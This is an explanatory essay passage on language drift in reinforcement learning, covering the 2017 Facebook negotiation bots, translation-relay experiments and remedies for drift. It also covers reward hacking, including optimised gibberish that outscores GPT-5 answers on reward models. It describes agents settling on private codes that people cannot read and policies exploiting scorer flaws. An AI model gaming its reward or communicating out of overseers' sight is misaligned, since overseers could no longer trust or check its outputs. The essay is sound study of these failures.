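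Lewis and colleagues do not report a run with only one of the safeguards, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They used 4,086 simulated negotiations in this stage, fewer than the human dialogues they had collected.

### How the repaired system performed

The researchers also tested a planning method called dialogue rollouts. Before each turn, the model drafts ten candidate messages, simulates the rest of the negotiation five times for each, and sends the one with the highest expected score. Rollouts don't change the model's weights, so they can be combined with either kind of training. The table gives each system's average score followed by its opponent's, counting failed negotiations as zero.

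| System | Against the imitation model | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The reinforcement-learning model beat its training partner, an imitation model, by 7.1 points to 4.2, but it lost to people by 4.3 to 5.0. It also scored lower against people than the model it started from, which scored 4.7. Its completed deals with people were slightly better than the starting model's, at 6.4 points compared with 6.2, so its lower overall score came from negotiations that failed. Lewis and colleagues explain that the goal-driven models tended to rephrase the same demand on every turn. This worked on the imitation model, but people often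 preferred to walk away with nothing.

Lewis and colleagues claim that their reinforcement-learning agents outperformed the imitation model in negotiations with people. This is true of completed deals, where the system combining reinforcement learning with rollouts averaged 8.0 points. With failed negotiations included, it scored 4.6, about the same as plain imitation. The best result against people came from rollouts without reinforcement learning. The reward had fitted the policy to one compliant opponent, a form of over-optimisation that occurred while the output was still readable English.

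Perplexity partly measures how readable the model's language was. On human messages from the test set, it rose from 5.47 for the imitation model to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. The model therefore gave each token of human text about 7% less probability on average, which makes a typical message of seven or eight words about 40% less likely. But a model that bargains harder should assign lower probability to some human messages, and Lewis and colleagues caution that the change may reflect strategy as much as language. The average rank that the model gave the real human message among 2,083 candidates changed little, from 521.8 to 517.6.

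The researchers also read the messages that were not in the training data and judged the overwhelming majority to be fluent English. The most common fault they mention in the combined system is incoherence. It would open with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which annoyed its human partners. Few of them seemed to realise they were negotiating with a machine.

None of these figures come from the runs that produced gibberish. Every system in the table was trained either without reinforcement learning or with both safeguards. Lewis and colleagues report no score, agreement rate or perplexity for the runs in which both agents learned.

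### The Alice and Bob transcript

The famous transcript isn't in the paper. Adrienne LaFrance published it in *The Atlantic* on 20 June 2017, in an article that Nextgov also ran as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). The transcript has twelve messages, six from each bot. Bob opens with "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. Alice replies "balls have zero to me" and repeats "to me" seven more times.

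After that, Alice's messages differ only in whether the balls "have zero", "have 0" or "have a ball", and in the length of the loop that follows. Bob's differ mainly in how many times "i" occurs. Four of Alice's six messages end on a dangling "to", possibly because the software cut them at a length limit. The transcript ends without showing a deal.

The version that most people saw contains an error. In July, Fast Co. Design, the design section of the business magazine *Fast Company*, quoted two lines with an extra "can" in Bob's: "I can can I I everything else". Other reports copied the error.

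Parts of the exchange look like the loops that language models produce even when they aren't trained with a reward. In the published experiments, the software sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and low temperatures make loops more likely. If the failed runs used the same setting, decoding may account for some of the repetition. Garbled input could account for more, because once Bob's messages stopped resembling the training data, Alice's network was continuing from text it had never learned to handle. On the day the transcript appeared, the linguist Mark Liberman compared it to Google Translate's output for certain kinds of nonsense, in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017).

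A Facebook spokesperson told LaFrance that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in successful negotiations. In other runs, the spokesperson said, the bots' English stayed readable but they developed bad strategies. The occasional successes are weak evidence that the bots could bargain well in unreadable language, because a deal only requires the two recorded divisions to match. Two agents that ignored the messages and settled on a fixed habit, such as always giving Bob the hats, could also reach deals.

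Facebook has not published the average score or agreement rate for the garbled runs. Comparing these with the imitation model's average of 5.4 and agreement rate of 87.9% would show whether the runs had got stuck at a poor setting or had kept improving while their wording drifted. The transcript also does not show whether the bots had a working code, since that depends on how each responded to changes in the other's messages.

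### A software bug or an incomplete reward

The two researchers who spoke publicly gave the same explanation. Dhruv Batra, a co-author, told Fast Co. Design that there was "no reward to sticking to English language". Mike Lewis, the first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that in some early experiments the team rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal. He said that after thousands of conversations with each other, the agents "started using words in ways that people wouldn't". He called this neither important nor particularly surprising.

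The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*, an article meant to calm the panic, gives a different cause, reporting that "a software bug was found and fixed". Fast Co. Design had earlier written of a mistake in programming. A bug normally means that a program does something other than what its programmers wrote it to do. By the researchers' account, the program calculated the points correctly and raised them as intended. The fault was in the objective, which left English out, so checking the code for errors would not have fixed it.

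Lewis told Snopes that the team later used established techniques "to reward them for using English correctly". This is a loose description of the published system, in which the reward depends only on the deal. Supervised training and the frozen partner keep the agent's English intact.

Several reports misdescribed the reward. Rash (2017), in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, wrote that the bots received points for efficiency, although the published reward contains no such term. The discount factor changes how much weight each token gets in the update, but a long negotiation earns as many points as a short one. Alice's messages were also longer than the human average, at 18 or 20 words compared with 7.6.

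The idea of an efficient shorthand probably comes partly from an example Batra gave Fast Co. Design. He said that if he repeated "the" five times, a listener might take it to mean five copies of an item. He was describing how agents can invent codewords in general, not translating Bob's messages. Reporters later offered translations. Quartz suggested that "iii" might stand for "want" or "orange", but the game had no oranges. Kahn (2026) reads "i i can i i i everything else" as a claim to three items, with the rest going to Alice (*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*). Neither Quartz nor Kahn cites evidence from the runs.

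### From a stopped experiment to a "shutdown"

The first reports hardly mentioned the bots' language. When Facebook announced the work on 14 June 2017, *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017) presented it as a step towards a personal digital assistant. By 16 June, LaFrance had picked out what she called "a buried line" about the bots' divergence from English, in a passage that Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) reproduced. Three days later, The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) described that language as "mostly gibberish".

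The idea that Facebook had stopped something came from the Fast Co. Design article of 14 July. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* (2017) quotes that article's summary of the researchers' response: "Then they stopped it." According to the article, the researchers had stopped the use of a private language. It raised the question of whether people should let machines develop such languages, but did not claim that anyone at Facebook was afraid.

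Its timing helped the story spread. The next day Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened human civilisation, and on 24 July Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called such warnings irresponsible. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story then spread. On 29 July, the website Inquisitr combined the Bob and Alice lines with a comparison to Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times published its version a day later and linked to Inquisitr, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS.

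As the story spread, reports went from saying that Facebook had stopped a way of talking to saying that it had stopped an AI system, and they added a motive. FactorDaily repeated the Tech Times claim that the company had to pull the plug "because things got out of hand". Digital Journal wrote in its opening of "concerns we could lose control of AI", and EEJournal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* preserves that opening. According to PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow*, the system had "grown fed up" with the inconsistencies of English.

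On 31 July, *The Independent* reported that Facebook "has shut down two artificial intelligences", wording that survives in a copy on the robotics site Robohub. The newspaper later amended the article, *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017). The headline still says the robots were shut down, but the text now says Facebook abandoned an experiment, with a note that the programs were not doing the work required and that fear had nothing to do with it.

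Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the experiments that produced bots that did not use English as people do, and changed the method. In a Facebook post dated 31 July, reported by Business Standard, Batra also wrote that changing the parameters of an experiment was not "shutting down AI". If it were, he argued, every AI researcher would be shutting down AI whenever they stopped a job on a machine.

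Facebook's blog post of 14 June described the frozen partner and the supervised training, and explained that they were meant to keep the bots from drifting out of English. So the researchers had ended the faulty runs and built the replacement at least six weeks before the headlines about a shutdown. They could not have been reacting to Musk's argument with Zuckerberg, which began a month after the post. The reports were right that Facebook had ended some runs over the bots' language, but it did so because those runs were no use for building a bot that could negotiate with people.

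The claim continued to spread after the corrections. Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (July 2021) responded to social media posts that repeated it, often beside pictures of sinister robots. The story came up again in early 2026, when bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posted about wanting private channels. Batra told Kahn that he was watching the "same movie" again, although the cause was almost certainly different. The Moltbook bots' weights were fixed, so no reward was changing their language as they talked. They were more likely imitating text from their training data, which Batra noted would have included press coverage of his experiment.

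## Why a task reward lets language drift

The Facebook bots started with English, and it worked, so the lack of a reward for using English does not fully explain why they stopped. A game small enough to solve by hand shows one way two agents that learn together can abandon a language that works.

### Two agents and two codes

Suppose a speaker has to request some number of hats. It can write the request in English, or it can use a code that repeats a word once for each hat. The speaker uses English with probability $p$, and the listener reads the message as English with probability $q$. When both use English, they earn 10 points. When both use the repetition code, they earn 7, because the listener sometimes miscounts. When they differ, they earn nothing. The expected reward is

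$$J=10pq+7(1-p)(1-q)$$

Training moves $p$ in whichever direction raises $J$. The slope of $J$ in $p$ is $10q-7(1-q) = 17q-7$, which is positive only when $q$ is above 7/17, or about 0.41. Using English more often therefore raises $J$ only if the listener reads messages as English more than about 41% of the time. The game is symmetrical, so the listener's slope is $17p-7$ and its threshold is also about 0.41.

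If both start at 0.3, both slopes are −1.9. Each update makes both agents use English less, which makes the slopes steeper, until $p$ and $q$ reach 0. The reward rises throughout, from 4.3 to 7, so a chart of it would look like a successful run. The end point is a local optimum. Neither agent gains by trying English alone, and even if they moved back together, they would earn less than 7 until both used English more than 82% of the time. If one agent starts above 0.41 and the other below, and their step sizes are equal, the pair ends in the code when $p+q$ starts below 14/17, or about 0.82.

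Freezing the listener at $q = 0.9$ changes the outcome, because the speaker's slope is then 8.3 whatever $p$ is. The speaker moves all the way to English and earns 9. Facebook's frozen partner applied the same kind of pressure. Freezing helps only if the listener already reads English well, since a listener frozen at $q = 0.3$ would push the speaker into the code.

A bonus for English is less reliable. If the speaker earns 2 extra points whenever it uses English, its threshold falls from 0.41 to 5/17, or about 0.29, so a speaker that starts at 0.3 begins to move slowly towards English. But the bonus doesn't depend on how the listener reads the message, so the listener's threshold stays at 0.41. The listener keeps moving towards the code, and the speaker soon follows. A bonus of 4 points is enough to move this pair to English instead.

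Now suppose both codes earn a reward of 10. The speaker's slope becomes $20q-10$, and the pair ends in English if $p+q$ starts above 1 and in the code if it starts below. Both end points earn the maximum reward, so longer training would not bring English back. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove a related result for reasoning models: a reward for the final answer alone does not limit how far the text before it can drift.

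A model with good English would start well above either threshold, so the example explains its drift only if one large choice is really many small ones. That seems reasonable, because a vocabulary involves thousands of separate choices, and a model's habits are weaker for rare words than for common ones. Some changes, such as dropping "the", also barely affect understanding, so a listener that is still learning can adapt to one before the next arrives. This mechanism is possible, but the example uses invented payoffs and does not show what happened at Facebook.

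### A relay from French to German

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, built a task that let them measure drift directly. Agent A translates a French sentence into English, and agent B translates A's English into German. They first trained each agent separately on human translations of TED talks, then trained the two together on 30,000 captioned images. B learned by likelihood training on the reference German. A learned by REINFORCE, the method Facebook had used, and its reward was the log-probability that B gave to the reference German. The joint training did not use the human English versions of the captions, so the researchers could check A's messages against them.

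They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures how many of an output's single words and runs of two, three and four words also occur in a human reference. It combines the four shares into a score from 0 to 100, with a deduction for output that is too short. One reference caption was "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table". After training on the task reward, A's version was "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" five more times. The reference contains "table" once, so BLEU counts only one match for it. The output therefore matches on 6 of its 13 words, 2 of its 12 pairs ("on the" and "the table"), 1 of its 11 triples and none of its runs of four. B nevertheless turned it into good German about an older man in a black shirt looking at the table.

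| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training only | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| A frozen, B trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Task reward + image match | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task reward + Wikipedia language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task reward + Wikipedia language model + image match | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Task reward + caption language model | 25.05 | 27.66 |
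| Task reward + caption language model + image match | 26.24 | 27.86 |

The task reward raised German BLEU from 16.30 to 24.51, while English BLEU fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Most of the German gain did not require drift, since B reached 22.37 with A frozen, just by getting used to captions. Letting A change added about 2 points of German BLEU and lowered English BLEU by nearly 15. Every version with an extra constraint on A also scored higher in German than the version without one. As in the 7-point version of the game, the agents had settled on a code that worked less well than something closer to English, although the constraints may also have helped by giving A a more informative training signal.

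According to Lee and colleagues, A's messages initially became far too long because nothing rewarded A for producing the token that ends a sentence, and it tended to repeat the same token. The repetition did not harm the translation and may have made the message more robust. B didn't have this problem because its training text showed where each sentence should end. The researchers then capped each English message at the length of the French sentence, and the score of 12.38 was measured with that cap.

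Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeated the relay with a different way of computing A's updates, with and without a cap on message length. English BLEU fell from 29.39 to 14.5 without the cap and to 23.41 with it, while German BLEU was about 27 in both cases. In their set-up, more than half the drop in English BLEU came from overlong messages. The rest was real drift, since a separate language model still assigned the capped messages a far lower probability than the originals.

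Some words acquired new meanings. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, A wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions whose English reference contained "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. In a caption about a "punk" on a rock, B correctly translated the word as "kind", the German for child, so A and B had come to share a new meaning for "punk". A correct translation isn't always evidence of a shared code, because B had learned from thousands of captions what captions usually describe and could have guessed some words that A's message left out.

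### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift is loss of fluency or grammar, as when one of their speakers described a picture of two children by a tent as "it is camping camping", with "camping" repeated many more times. They measure structural drift by the log-probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the message. Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to, as with "punk" and with one speaker's use of "tree" for the ground. They measure semantic drift with a language model that also sees the picture.

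Pragmatic drift occurs when the listener interprets a message differently from how a person would. The message can still be grammatical and true. To detect this drift, Lazaridou and colleagues used a game in which a speaker describes one of two similar pictures and a listener picks the one described, so guessing would succeed half the time. They compared how often the listener trained with the speaker chose correctly with how often people did when reading the same messages.

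| How the speaker learned | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human captions | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then task reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then task reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and task reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Task reward to choose among a frozen model's captions | 83% | 86% |
| Task reward only, no English | 98% | 50% |

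The speaker with no English did best with its own listener and no better than chance with people. The task reward made a captioning model more successful with its partner but less successful with people, much as Facebook's repaired bot beat its training partner and lost to human players. A KL penalty almost eliminated the "camping" loops but recovered less than half of the lost success with people. The best speaker in the table used an unchanged captioning model to generate 20 captions, and the reward trained only a small additional network to choose one of them.

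Even that arrangement does not rule out pragmatic drift. In another test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture. At first, people picked the right picture 92% of the time and the speaker's own listener 88%. When Lazaridou and colleagues also let training change the parts of both agents that process images, the listener's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one case, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", and its listener picked the right picture even though the caption was true of both. A check of grammar or accuracy would not have found a fault in the caption, but it had evidently taken on some further meaning for the two agents, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture.

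*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a protocol that directly tests whether agents use terms with the same meaning. The protocol shows agents the same events, approves only the terms they apply in nearly the same way, and repeats the check later in case meanings have shifted. It reduced disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51%. But it compares the agents with each other, so two agents that had both come to use "punk" for "child" could pass unless the test also included an agent that uses the word as people do.

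### What each remedy preserves

| Remedy | What it preserves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from a language model | Fluency | The message may not match what it describes |
| Match with an image | The link between message and scene | Grammar |
| Seeded iterated learning | The regular patterns of the starting model | Rare words |
| Multitask training | The listener's original reading of instructions | Grammar, which the experiment held fixed |

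A language-model reward adds the log-probability of A's message under a model trained on human English. Lee and colleagues point out that a fluent but irrelevant sentence would satisfy this reward, such as a definition of democracy from an agent that has to report two elephants and a lion. The failures they observed were milder. With this reward, the description of the old man became nearly grammatical but lost the word "black", and the agent added quotation marks to the end, probably because they are common in language models' training text. The reward favours probable text, and the results on decoding showed that the most probable text is not typical of human writing.

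To preserve meaning, Lee and colleagues used the photographs that came with the captions. A separate network scored how well A's English matched the picture, and A received this score as an additional reward. On its own, this reward barely helped the English, which reached a BLEU of only 14.20, because a string of relevant nouns can match a picture well. Combined with a Wikipedia language model, the reward raised English BLEU from 21.63 to 23.65. Training the language model on captions instead of Wikipedia helped more, raising BLEU to 25.05 without any pictures, and adding pictures then gained about another point. Grounding therefore helped partly by making up for a language model trained on the wrong kind of text. Grounding also requires a picture for every message, which a negotiation doesn't have.

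Seeded iterated learning needs neither pictures nor further human text. It alternates between two copies of the agent, a student and a teacher:

1. Copy the student to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the task together with its partner. In the relay, this took 4,000 updates.
3. Have the teacher translate the training sentences, using greedy decoding.
4. Train the student to imitate those translations for only 200 updates.
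5. Give the student's partner 300 updates to adapt to it, and start again from the new student.

The method relies on a short imitation stage. In 200 updates, the student picks up patterns that recur across many sentences, including the teacher's improvements at the task, but has little time to memorise irregular ones, which include much of the drift. Lu and colleagues took the idea from research on human language, in which each generation learns from a limited sample of the previous generation's speech and tends to make the language more regular. Learners in that research start from nothing, whereas Lu and colleagues start each student from the previous student so that it keeps its English.

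The method reached a German BLEU of 28.29 and an English BLEU of 29.4, the same as before joint training. In most rounds a separate language model assigned the student's English a higher probability than the teacher's, which supports the explanation. When the researchers stopped the procedure partway and continued with ordinary task training, the English deteriorated immediately while the task score kept rising, so the drift was evidently not just an accident of the first few updates.

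Some sentences can still be odd when the English score is unchanged, though. For a caption about a man cooking burgers on a black grill, the new method produced "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue". Twenty-two people compared the outputs in pairs. When shown the French source, they preferred the new method's English to the drifted agent's in 88% of cases, and to that of the agent before joint training in 60%. The 60% result is too close to even to be conclusive with so few comparisons.

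The main alternative was to mix task training with likelihood training on human text, as Facebook had done. In the relay this worked about as well, but the researchers had to balance the two kinds of training. With a small weight on the human text, English BLEU dropped to 19.16. With a large weight it rose to 30.84, but German BLEU fell to 24.64. A middle setting gave 29.73 for English and 27.35 for German.

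*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, found that mixing in human text can fail late in training. After about 150,000 steps the English score suddenly collapsed, and giving the human text more weight only delayed this. At about the same time, the updates from the task and from the human text began to point in opposing directions. The human text came from talks and the task used captions, so the two objectives may have come to require incompatible changes, but the timing alone does not prove this. Facebook's run was far too short to reveal a failure this late. Seeded iterated learning had a different weakness, in that its agents assigned a lower likelihood to human translations. Mixing human text into the teacher's training, while the student still only imitated the teacher, avoided the collapse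 and reduced this weakness.

Multitask training changes the incentives instead. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses a game much like the version above in which both codes earn a reward of 10. An instructor sees one of two shapes and sends either "push red" or "push blue", and an executor pushes a button. Let $a$ be the probability that the instructor names the right button, and $b$ the probability that the executor pushes the button named. Both are rewarded when the executor pushes the right button, so they also succeed if the instructor names the wrong button and the executor pushes the other one. If $a+b$ starts below 1, the executor ends up reversing the messages. For example, if $a$ starts at 0.3 and $b$ at 0.6, the executor learns to push blue on "push red", even though it mostly followed the messages at first.

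Adding a second task in which the right buttons are swapped can prevent drift. The second task has its own instructor but the same executor, and both instructors start with the same habits. The first instructor's messages are wrong for its task 70% of the time, which rewards the executor for reversing its reading of them. The second instructor sends the same messages, but they are right for its task 70% of the time, which rewards the executor equally for keeping its reading. At the start, these two pressures cancel. The instructors then adapt to the executor, which still pushes the named button 60% of the time, and their messages begin to strengthen the original meaning. Jacob and colleagues prove that the executor in this game never drifts if it starts out pushing the named button more than half the time. Their proof assumes that each agent has a single adjustable number and that the instructors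 start out identical.

They also tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor chose from 500 common human-written orders and an executor controlled the units. The fixed list kept the grammar from drifting, but the executor's interpretation could still drift. After training on a single version of the game, the executor sometimes built spearmen when the order was for swordsmen. Jacob and colleagues suspect it did this because spearmen were slightly stronger, so building them helped win games. Training on three versions with different unit strengths reduced such errors by about a third.

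To test how well the executors would follow people, the researchers paired them with an instructor that only imitated human orders. The executor trained on one version won 86.9% of its games with its own instructor and 59.2% with the human-like one. An executor trained on about the same total number of games, spread over three versions, won 76.5% and 60.7%. With this amount of training, using several versions made the executor depend less on its own instructor but hardly improved its results with the human-like one. Trained on three times as many games, the multitask executor won 90.6% and 67.2%.

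### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

These results are mostly of historical interest. The translation agents were small recurrent networks with 256 hidden units, and they had learned only the English in their training sets. A current language model has much firmer habits, so in the two-code game it would start much closer to $p=1$. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which argues that agents trained together could settle on a private code, still cites the 2019 relay as its evidence that pretrained agents drift.

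Some newer evidence suggests that pretraining alone does not prevent drift. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained pretrained language models to play a text version of *Among Us*, in which crewmates discuss who among them is a hidden killer and then vote. They rewarded each crewmate's message according to how it changed the other crewmates' beliefs about the killer's identity. This doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with standard reinforcement learning, and the crewmates learned to accuse suspects and give evidence in English. But when the KL penalty was too weak, the models' messages turned from English into random tokens within a few iterations. Training all the crewmates at once also led to degenerate strategies. Both failures fit the earlier pattern, in which drift is worst when nothing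 constrains the language and the listeners are learning too.

Training a model to negotiate no longer has to produce gibberish. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model with 30 billion weights on the economic value of its deals. The model progressed from naive bargaining to elaborate verbal persuasion and earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including a version of GPT-5.4. It also did well against counterparts it had not met in training. They would not have understood a code known only to a training partner, so the model must have kept to language that other models could follow.

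This is weaker evidence against drift than it appears, because most such systems avoid the conditions that produced drift. *IB-RL* (2026) notes that earlier work on negotiation and persuasion trains one agent against fixed data or a fixed simulator, which is equivalent to freezing the listener. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), in which a model sets itself problems and learns from its answers, includes a KL term. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) is closer to the relay. Its updates apply to the negotiation dialogue, but a language model judges only the final text that the dialogue produces. The developers also removed the KL penalty to allow more exploration. A direct test would be to train two large models together on a task reward, without a KL penalty or human text, and then pair each with people or unfamiliar models. *IB-RL* has part of this design, since it trains two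 separate models against each other and judges them outside that pairing.

Language drift in a modern multi-agent run may also have causes unrelated to the reward. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on games of trust and cooperation, repeating the training with different random seeds. In the runs that did poorly, the models' language eventually drifted, often until they no longer followed the required answer format. The paper traced this to bad updates caused by a training-inference mismatch.

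## Gibberish that a learned reward model scores highly

In the translation relay, garbled English survived because the reward barely depended on the quality of the English. A learned reward model may instead score gibberish above good prose, in which case training moves the policy towards gibberish.

### How a reward model learns its scores

Developers usually fit a reward model to human comparisons. A person sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a network learns to give that reply the higher score. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) gives the loss as

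$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\bigl(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $y^+$ is the reply the person chose, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss. If the chosen reply scores 2 and the other 0.5, the model gives the person's choice a probability of 82%, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 18% and the loss is 1.70. Adding 100 to every score would not change these probabilities or losses, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores from the same model.

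The comparisons cover mostly fluent text, and many scoring rules can fit them equally well but score other text differently. Suppose the replies in the data use the word "certainly" at most twice, people slightly prefer the ones that use it, and the reward model learns to add 0.3 points per use. This adds at most 0.6 points on the training data, but a reply that uses the word forty times gains 12, which could easily outweigh everything else about it. The summary in Lambert's hypothetical case, which repeated one obscure word forty times, could win in this way. However, a network does not have to extrapolate in a straight line, so unfamiliar text may also score very low.

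Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found gibberish that reward models score highly. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise a reward model's score, but scrambled its output into gibberish before the reward model scored it. They tried two ways of scrambling and two reward models. The reward model based on Llama ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

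| Text | Average score, Llama-based reward model | Average score, Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Optimised gibberish, first scrambling method | 33.64 | 16.86 |
| Optimised gibberish, second scrambling method | 43.78 | 14.81 |

The optimised gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers in at least 92% of cases in every set-up. Random tokens almost never did, so unfamiliar text does not score highly in general. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, an output that repeated strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story. In one set-up, the gibberish's average score rose from about 7 for the first 1,792 tokens to over 30 for the full 2,048, although the added tokens were also meaningless and could not justify the increase.

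The scrambling ruled out readable output from the start, and Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty. Their results show that reinforcement learning can find high-scoring gibberish, but not that a policy that starts out writing English would come to produce it.

### How a policy finds the flaw

At first, the policy's replies resemble the comparison data, so the scores are reasonably reliable and training on them improves the replies. Suppose one of eight replies to a prompt then happens to use "certainly" three times. It scores slightly above the average of the eight, and the update makes all its tokens more probable, including the third "certainly". Soon three uses are common, and a few replies use the word four or five times. Those replies now score highest.

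The comparison data contain no such replies, so the reward model has not learned to penalise them. Each further use of "certainly" still adds 0.3 points, and training shifts probability to it from the words the sentence needs. Eventually nearly every reply consists of "certainly" and little else. The eight replies to a prompt then score much the same, so none is far above the average and the policy has little left to learn from.

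The gradual route matters because training can reinforce only text that the policy has sampled. With the 512 replies per batch that Zhang and colleagues used, a nonsense string with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in 2,000 batches. But if the policy can reach the same string through three successive changes, each with a chance of 1 in 100 and each raising the score, the first change appears about five times in every batch. Once training has made that change common, the second appears about as often, and the third does the same once the second is common.

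If the texts between good English and high-scoring gibberish score badly, they form a barrier, and the policy may stay at a local optimum where it writes good English. The low scores for random tokens suggest that such barriers exist. Zhang and colleagues' policy did not have to cross one from English, because its scrambled output was gibberish from the beginning. In the one run for which they report it, the average score before training was −18.15.

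*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes this process as a shift away from the text used to train the reward model. The score keeps rising even after the replies start getting worse, so developers can't detect the decline from the score.

### Two early cases

The problem predates chat models and can also occur when the scorer isn't a neural network. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise news articles and rewarded it with ROUGE, a family of formulas that measure overlap with a human-written summary. They had five people rate each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

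| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Reward and likelihood together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the best ROUGE score and the worst ratings. Its summaries tended to end in fragments. A summary about a Formula One race began with two good sentences, then broke down into "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50, while the more readable summaries from the other two models scored 42 and 44.

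The formula for ROUGE may explain why fragments raise the score. The version that Paulus and colleagues report is essentially twice the number of matching words divided by the combined length of the two summaries, so adding a word raises the expected score whenever its chance of adding a match is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.39, a stray "in" or "and" needs only about a 20% chance. Adding likelihood training on human summaries penalised such fragments, and readers preferred the resulting summaries to those from likelihood training alone.

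In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to write 40-token texts, with a reward of 1 if a learned classifier labelled the text positive and 0 otherwise. One run used REINFORCE alone and another added a KL penalty.

| Training | Texts labelled positive | KL divergence from the original model | Share of tokens in a text that are distinct |
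|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Reward only | 100% | 80.07 | 0.27 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 98% | 5.98 | 0.85 |

A share of 0.27 means that a typical text had only about 11 different tokens. The KL penalty prevented this and lowered the reward by two percentage points. Training without the penalty did not always cause repetition. When the reward was for negative texts, REINFORCE alone also reached 100%, and the share of distinct tokens fell only to 0.83.

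In another task, the model received a reward if the text contained the word "amazing" at least once. With REINFORCE alone, it wrote passages such as "so amazing which so amazing it is amazing so amazing haha", although repeats earned nothing extra. Making "amazing" more likely at every token still raised the expected reward, because the policy samples its words at random. If each of 40 tokens has a 5% chance of being "amazing", the text contains the word 87% of the time. At 20% per token, it almost always does. The policy could also have learned to write a good sentence containing the word once, but the reward did not favour that. This example is therefore closer to language drift than to the summaries, where the scorer gave the broken text higher scores.

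### The optimum with a KL penalty

If training maximises the reward alone, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or divides it among several that tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it would occur even with a perfect scorer. But a perfect scorer would give its highest score to a good text, so collapse explains why outputs become alike but not why they become nonsense, which requires a flaw in the scorer.

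A KL penalty changes the optimum. Write $r(x)$ for the reward of a text $x$, $\pi(x)$ for its probability under the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ for its probability under the reference model. The objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x\pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

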